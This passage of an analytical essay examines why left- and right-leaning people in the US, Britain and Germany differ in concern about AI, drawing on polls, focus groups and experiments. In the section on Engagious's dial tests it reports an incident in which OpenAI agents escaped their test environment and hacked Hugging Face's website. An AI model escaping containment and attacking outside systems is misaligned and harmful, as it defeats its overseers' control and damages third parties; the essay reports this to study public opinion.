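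The opposition also extends to the state. In *The year tech started losing*, Weigel (2026) describes a bipartisan revolt against Flock, whose AI-powered cameras read license plates. Lovely (2026) notes in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* that when Sanders opposed the cameras, many right-wing users praised him while insisting that they still disliked him. Yet Bannon wants Trump to rein in AI by executive order, so at least some right-wing populists are comfortable with strong government power when their own side holds it.

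These divisions make the acceleration hypothesis harder to apply to the left or the right as a whole, because *a* may be small. But the hypothesis also predicts that conservatives who distrust Big Tech worry more about extinction than conservatives who admire it. No published poll seems to have made this comparison.

Bannon fits the prediction, but many Republicans in Congress don't. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) found that they deeply distrusted the largest AI companies and dismissed their warnings of disaster as a money grab. Like Sacks, they treat the warnings as a reason to suspect the companies rather than the technology.

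### Does the left think AI is fake?

A similar suspicion is common among left-wing intellectuals. In *The left is missing out on AI*, an early 2026 essay in Transformer, Dan Kagan-Kans argues that much of the left has convinced itself that AI is a trick. He finds that *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1* have all published versions of the claim that a chatbot doesn't understand anything because it only predicts which word is likely to come next. The writer Cory Doctorow calls it "spicy autocomplete".

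Kagan-Kans traces the idea largely to the linguist Emily Bender, who helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models in 2021. Bender argues that a model trained only on text learns which words go together but can't learn what they mean, even in principle, because it has no access to the things they describe. This is a philosophical claim about meaning, so no improvement in AI could refute it. Kagan-Kans thinks many people who repeat it have mistaken it for a claim about what AI can do.

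Kagan-Kans replies that predicting the next word is much harder than it sounds. To do it well across billions of cases, a system may have to build some internal picture of the world. Developers also no longer train models only to predict text, but reward them for answers that people prefer and train them to work through problems in steps. He compares the left's argument to a conservative argument that carbon dioxide can't matter to the climate because it makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. In both cases, people take a description of how something works as proof that its effects must be small.

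He also thinks left-wing critics contradict themselves when they accuse employers of planning to replace workers with AI but insist that AI can't do the work. The position is less contradictory than he suggests, since an employer can fire people and replace them with something worse, as Doctorow predicts. But the belief that AI can't do the work is hard to combine with a fear of extinction, because AI that can't do an accountant's job is unlikely to overpower humanity.

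In the essay, Kagan-Kans acknowledges that the left has reasons to be suspicious. Technology companies spent years promoting cryptocurrencies, and their leaders are now racing to build AI while warning that it could destroy the world. Kagan-Kans also excludes most left-of-center politicians from his criticism. Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator in New York, told him that the constituents who come to him are worried about what AI can do, not dismissive of it.

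The technology writer Brian Merchant answered in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. His evidence is that most Americans are more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, that local groups have often stopped data centers, and that laws to regulate AI have majority support in several states. The public also backed the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly to keep studios from using AI against them. Merchant credits much of this to left-liberal criticism of AI's effects on workers, energy use and artists, though he admits that AI companies helped by talking about automating everyone's job.

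Kagan-Kans mostly asks whether the left understands how powerful AI may become, while Merchant mostly asks whether the public shares the left's hostility to it, so both could be right. Merchant does not call AI useless, and told an interviewer for the Carnegie Endowment that there isn't much debate over whether it can write code. But he gives the left too much credit for the public's hostility to AI. Republicans were more worried than Democrats in 2023, and they are unlikely to have got their worries from progressive environmental groups and unions.

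Bracy leads TechEquity, a progressive group that campaigns for AI regulation in California, but in *The Critics are Right* she mostly sides with Kagan-Kans. She thinks the left talks too much about corporate power and "surveillance capitalism", phrases that don't move most people, and that the right talks more effectively about children, relationships and what it means to be human. If she is correct, worry about concentrated power may motivate progressive activists, while ordinary progressives worry about AI for more personal reasons.

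### Why the hype argument is a problem for the hypothesis

For some left-wing writers, fear of concentrated power has the opposite effect from the one step 3 requires. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) starts with Musk's fortune of more than $900 billion and the sale of SpaceX shares, which relied heavily on the promise of superintelligence. She calls this promise speculative hype rooted in cult-like beliefs. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, Hedges (2026) sees the greatest danger in the "military-contracting capitalists" behind AI, not in the technology.

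O'Sullivan (2025) gives a reason for this position in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. Technology leaders present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe, so anyone who believes them has a reason to give them more power. By that logic, people who distrust billionaires more should believe less in extinction from AI, and *b* would be negative.

The best reply is that the effect of distrust depends on how capable people think AI is. Someone who distrusts Musk has very good reason to fear for humanity if they think he may soon own a machine smarter than everyone else combined, but not if they think his AI is just an advanced autocomplete. As AI improved, more progressives could have come to believe that such a machine was possible soon. This would explain why hostility to billionaires, which existed long before ChatGPT, produced no gap in extinction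 concern in 2023 but could have helped produce one by 2026.

The writers who dismiss AI may also be unusual on the left. Lovely complained in Jacobin in early 2024 that the left was quiet about extinction, and Kagan-Kans made a similar complaint two years later. Yet by September 2026, most liberals in YouGov's poll were concerned about extinction. Liberals either changed their minds very quickly that year or had never agreed with the magazines.

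Even so, the skeptics leave the hypothesis less room. For worry about inequality to explain the whole partisan gap in YouGov's early 2026 poll, *b* would have to be about 0.34. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a quarter of people think AI is hype and that *b* is −0.2 among them. If the two groups are otherwise similar, *b* among everyone else would have to be about

$$\frac{0.34 + 0.25 \times 0.2}{0.75} = 0.52$$

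That is higher than the Clearer Thinking study's average correlation of 0.48, which was probably already too high an estimate of *b*.

The reply also makes the hypothesis depend on a fourth belief, that AI is becoming very powerful. Researchers could test this by asking people how capable they expect AI to be. Among people who expect superintelligence, those who worry about concentrated power should be much more concerned about extinction than those who don't, but this difference should be small or absent among people who think AI is a fad.

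### Testing arguments on liberals and conservatives

One small set of focus groups suggests that ordinary liberals are not especially likely to dismiss the warnings as hype. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of research, on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while they listen to a message to show how they feel about each part.

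Engagious doesn't name a client or say how many people took part. The summary recommends a script for promoting AI safety rules, so an advocacy group may well have paid for the work. Findings like these can suggest why people react as they do, but they can't show how many liberals or conservatives share a reaction.

The script began with current problems, such as lost jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moved to future catastrophes. These included people using AI to gain control over others and AI threatening humanity on its own. It ended with six policies, including government tests of AI systems, a "kill switch" for emergencies and stronger controls on chip exports.

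The July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, to make catastrophe believable. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. If distrust of billionaires made people reject their warnings, we would expect liberals to be harder to persuade. Perhaps liberals took the warnings as admissions against the companies' own interests.

For August, Engagious replaced the executives with a real incident from July, in which AI agents from OpenAI escaped their test environment and hacked the website of Hugging Face, another AI company. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. The future dangers no longer seemed far-fetched to them, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". But the researchers had also changed the script to acknowledge that the danger sounded like science fiction, and they had replaced the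 claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing. These changes may explain part of the effect.

The dehumanization claim did slightly better with liberals than with conservatives, the reverse of what Bracy's account would suggest. The summary mentions no difference in how the two sides reacted to people using AI to gain control over others, the part of the script closest to the acceleration hypothesis. Participants on both sides supported the six policies even if they didn't worry about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted government action grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly.

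Conservatives were also more worried than liberals that other countries, especially China, would get control of advanced chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men feared that if the US regulated itself, nothing would restrain China. Trump voters in September's Politico poll cared about keeping the American lead in AI, and politicians often use the fear of China to argue for moving fast. But most of these conservative men supported a binding international agreement, which would restrain both countries.

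## Does the same pattern appear outside the United States?

In the United States, party cues and fear of concentrated power are hard to tell apart as explanations, because both fit the timing of the reversal. Other countries have much the same AI products, often from the same American companies, but different leaders. Left and right should therefore differ little elsewhere if the American gap comes from American party cues, but the gap should recur in other countries if it comes from left-wing distrust of concentrated wealth and power.

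Comparisons with other countries aren't a clean test, because people abroad also follow American politics. According to IT-Online's summary of a Pew report on 25 countries, trust in the United States to regulate AI is higher among people on the right and among Europeans who support right-leaning populist parties. A German who dislikes Trump may distrust American AI for much the same reason as a Democrat.

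People outside the United States also worry about AI. In *Concern and excitement about AI*, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) report that in the median of the same 25 countries, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited and 16% were more excited than concerned. About half were more concerned than excited in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. They compare people by age, gender, education and internet use, but not by ideology. Pew Research Center says it didn't ask about ideology in India, Indonesia or Kenya, which implies that it did in the other 22 countries, so the data for a much better test than any described below probably already exist.

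### Left and right in Britain

The most detailed comparison comes from Britain. In the 42nd British Social Attitudes report (*BSA 42*), Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) used a survey of the National Centre for Social Research's opinion panel to compare the most left-wing third of respondents (1,079 people) with the most right-wing third (1,078).

The British Social Attitudes left–right scale classifies respondents by how far they agree with statements about the economy, such as that big business benefits owners at the expense of workers, rather than by asking them to place themselves on the left or right. "Left-wing" here means, almost by definition, someone who objects to how wealth and power are distributed. That makes the scale better suited to testing the acceleration hypothesis than party identification is. A separate libertarian–authoritarian scale is closer to what Americans call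 social conservatism.

The survey asked how beneficial and how concerning people found eight uses of AI. Sippy and colleagues subtracted each person's concern rating from their benefit rating, for a score from −3 (all concern) to +3 (all benefit). The last column below shows how many more people on the left than on the right worried that each use would lead to job losses.

| Use of AI | Left | Right | Difference in score | Gap in worry about jobs |
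|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding who can get welfare | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 12 points |
| Facial recognition by police | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 9 points |
| Judging whether someone will repay a loan | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 9 points |
| Mental health chatbots | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 15 points |
| Detecting cancer risk | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 | not asked |
| Large language models, such as ChatGPT | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 11 points |
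| Robotic care assistants | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 18 points |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 | 13 points |

The right was more favorable to every use except driverless cars. These differences were mostly small, but they remained after Sippy and colleagues controlled for income, age, education, ethnicity and digital skills. They came mainly from greater worry on the left, not greater enthusiasm on the right. For example, about the same share of each side thought mental health chatbots were beneficial (36% and 35%), but 68% of the left and 59% of the right were concerned about them.

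American party cues don't easily explain this. Sippy and colleagues published their results in July 2025, before a clear partisan gap had appeared in the United States, so the British left can't simply have copied the American left. British party cues don't explain it either. The government of Labour, the main party of the left, promotes AI and has called it "a golden opportunity", so left-wing people who followed the party should have been warmer towards AI.

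The British results are good evidence that the left can be warier of AI without a leader telling it to be. They are much weaker evidence that the left is warier because it fears the power of AI companies. If that were the reason, we would expect left and right to disagree most about large language models, the product that made those companies famous, but they hardly disagree about them. They disagree most when a welfare office, a police force or a lender uses AI to make a decision about somebody. People on the left were more worried that facial recognition would lead to false accusations (63% versus 45%) and that AI would discriminate in welfare decisions (23% versus 8%). These worries are about what institutions do to individuals, which one could call a fear of power, but the left had them long before AI.

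The table also shows that a specific worry doesn't necessarily spread to AI as a whole. The gap in worry about jobs was widest for robotic care assistants (62% versus 44%), yet left and right gave this use almost the same overall score. Step 3 of the acceleration hypothesis requires a worry about power to spread much further, to human extinction. The chapter has no results on extinction or the concentration of power, so it can't test that step directly.

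### British views on regulation and tax

Sippy and colleagues write that support for regulation is "equally high" on the left and the right, which slightly overstates the similarity. In their data, laws and regulations would make 76% of the left and 70% of the right more comfortable with AI, while approval by a government regulator would reassure 58% and 55%. The 6-point gap on laws and regulations has a margin of error of at least ±4 points. In a regression with the same background traits, both left-right differences were small but statistically significant. Each point to the right on the scale was associated with about 11% lower odds of choosing laws and regulations, while the higher of two household income levels was associated with about 68% higher odds.

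The question also measures support for regulation only indirectly, because it asked what would make people more comfortable. People who are already comfortable, or whom no law could reassure, have no reason to choose laws. Still, most of the British right finds regulation reassuring, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that conservatives worry less because they dislike regulation.

Left and right disagree more about money. YouGov's *How do Britons think AI will impact the UK* reports that 47% of Britons would support a tax on work done by AI. Support was 55% to 58% among people who voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green at the last election, 38% among Conservative voters and 34% among voters for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. The gap of about 20 points is close to the 18-point gap between Harris and Trump voters over limiting tech companies' profits from AI. The left in both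 countries seems more eager to take some of the gains from the companies, although people who favor taxes in general will probably favor this one too.

Worry about AI extends beyond the British left, however. *UK Compass*, a report by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights based on a December 2025 survey of 2,911 adults, found that voters who had left Labour since the 2024 election were more worried about AI than those who had stayed. They saw more risks, felt less protected and were more likely to think the technology was moving too fast. The voters who left tended to go to the Greens if they still trusted the state to act and to Reform if they didn't.

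The report concludes that anxiety about AI is "reshaping the electoral map", but the evidence is only a correlation. People who are unhappy with the government may be gloomier about everything, including AI. As in the United States, people who stick with a governing party that promotes AI are less worried. That party is on the right in the United States and on the left in Britain, so this part of the evidence favors party loyalty over ideology as an explanation.

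### Two kinds of conservatism in Britain

The libertarian–authoritarian scale allows a rough comparison with Castelo and Ward's finding that socially conservative Americans were less comfortable with driverless cars and medical AI. In Britain, the most authoritarian third were also warier of driverless cars, averaging −0.9 compared with −0.4 for the most libertarian third. But the two groups scored cancer detection the same, and the authoritarian third were more favorable to facial recognition by police (1.6 versus 0.7) and to AI in welfare decisions (0.2 versus −0.5).

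Social conservatives seem to like AI when it helps the authorities keep order and dislike it when it disrupts ordinary life. Economic conservatives in Britain are a little more positive about nearly every use of AI. Conservatives can therefore appear warier or calmer in a survey depending partly on which uses of AI it mentions.

This also suggests how the American reversal could be consistent with the British results. The economic left may normally be somewhat warier of AI, and in the United States the liberal reputation of technology companies may have hidden this until the companies drew close to Trump. This explanation is speculative, but it would mean that both ideology and party cues affect concern about AI.

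### What using ChatGPT did to people's politics

All these comparisons assume that politics shapes attitudes to AI, but an experiment in Britain suggests that AI can also affect politics. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), YouGov recruited 1,041 working-age adults in July 2023 who already had ChatGPT accounts. The researchers encouraged a randomly chosen 504 of them to use ChatGPT for three tasks and told the other 537 to work without it. Participants improved a rude, badly written email about a dispute at work, judged two opposing articles and answered questions about a difficult text. They then gave their views on AI, social policy and, finally, their own political position.

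The researchers had preregistered the prediction that using AI would make people more afraid of losing their jobs and more negative about AI. Instead, fear of job loss didn't change, and attitudes toward AI became more positive.

| Outcome | Without ChatGPT | Effect of being encouraged to use it |
|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 49% agree | −10 points |
| Government should limit some forms of AI | 67% agree | −8 points |
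| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 62% agree | +9 points |
| Position from 0 (extremely left-wing) to 10 (extremely right-wing) | 4.6 | −0.33, a move to the left |

The group that used ChatGPT also gave more support to government training for workers. Haslberger and colleagues explain this combination as "sociotropic", meaning based on concern for society as well as oneself. Participants found the technology useful and expected to do well, but thought that others might not and should get help.

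People moved left and became less worried about humanity, which looks like the opposite of the American pattern but doesn't refute the idea that left-wing views cause worry. The move left was only 0.33 points, or about 0.15 standard deviations. If ideology were related to extinction concern as strongly as it was among Americans in September 2026, a move that small would raise the share who see a threat by roughly one percentage point. The 10-point drop in worry from using ChatGPT would completely hide that increase.

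The experiment is more informative about the reverse possibility, that experience with AI creates the link between politics and worry. Because ChatGPT use was randomly assigned, the tasks must have caused any real differences between the groups. If using AI makes people calmer and more left-wing, heavy users should be relaxed progressives, and growing AI use should shrink or reverse the gap in extinction concern. That effect can't explain why American liberals have become more worried.

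There is also good reason to doubt that participants moved left. They described their politics right after answering questions about unemployment benefits, job guarantees and training. Haslberger and colleagues acknowledge that people who had just supported left-wing policies may have felt obliged to call themselves left-wing, and their own mediation analysis supports this explanation. In the second task, participants judged two articles about a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, and only one group was encouraged to ask ChatGPT for help. If ChatGPT's answers favored the payment, they could have shifted participants' views on welfare without changing what participants expected AI to do to society.

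The later journal version, *Rage against the machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2025), gives less emphasis to this result. Its abstract mentions stronger support for policies that help people back into work, but no move to the left. The University of St.Gallen's summary, *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), doesn't mention a move to the left either, and it warns that the results reflect mid-2023, when few workplaces used such tools.

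The more secure findings still matter for step 3. People who used ChatGPT wanted the government to do more for workers and were less likely to think that AI threatened humanity, so concern about who loses from AI and fear for human survival can evidently move in opposite directions. But the experiment did not measure worry about concentrated power, and someone can want training for workers without resenting billionaires.

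### German Greens and American Democrats

Germany and the United States show a similar party pattern on a question about what people want from AI, not how much they fear it. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans in March 2024. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how important four features were when choosing an AI service: accuracy, safety (measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content), efforts to reduce bias, and the promotion of positive social values.

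Supporters of the German Green Party and of the US Democratic Party rated all four features as more important than supporters of other parties did. This gap differed clearly between the countries only for reducing bias, where it was 0.36 points larger in Germany (95% CI 0.05 to 0.66). So party differences over AI don't require American levels of polarization, and they existed in both countries before Trump returned to office.

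Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think party cues are responsible, since Green politicians have campaigned for strong rules against misinformation and hate speech online. Their method gives this some support because it held each person's left–right position constant, so the remaining difference is tied to supporting a particular party rather than being left-wing in general. If they are right, a gap outside the United States doesn't prove that party cues don't matter, because foreign parties send cues too.

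The German comparison, however, is between Green supporters, who were only 15% of the sample, and everyone else, including Social Democrats and other people on the left, so it isn't really a comparison of left and right. Democrats, by contrast, were 47% of the American sample. A person can also want a safe, accurate chatbot without being worried about AI. The experiment with political speeches, which also covered Germany and Italy, found no clear difference in how people on the left and right reacted.

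### Fear for human survival in Britain

Few British polls on AI risk seem to report results by party or ideology. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of British adults were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. Its report compares age groups on several questions but gives no figures by party.

As in the United States, the level of concern depends heavily on the question. Most Britons say they are concerned when a pollster mentions the danger from AI, but few bring it up themselves. In Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), people were asked, without any suggestions, to list the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. An estimated 9% of British adults would name AI, about as many as would name natural disasters (10%).

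The British evidence of a left–right gap is about police cameras, welfare decisions and jobs. We don't know whether the British left is also more afraid of human extinction from AI, and the small gap over large language models gives little reason to assume so.
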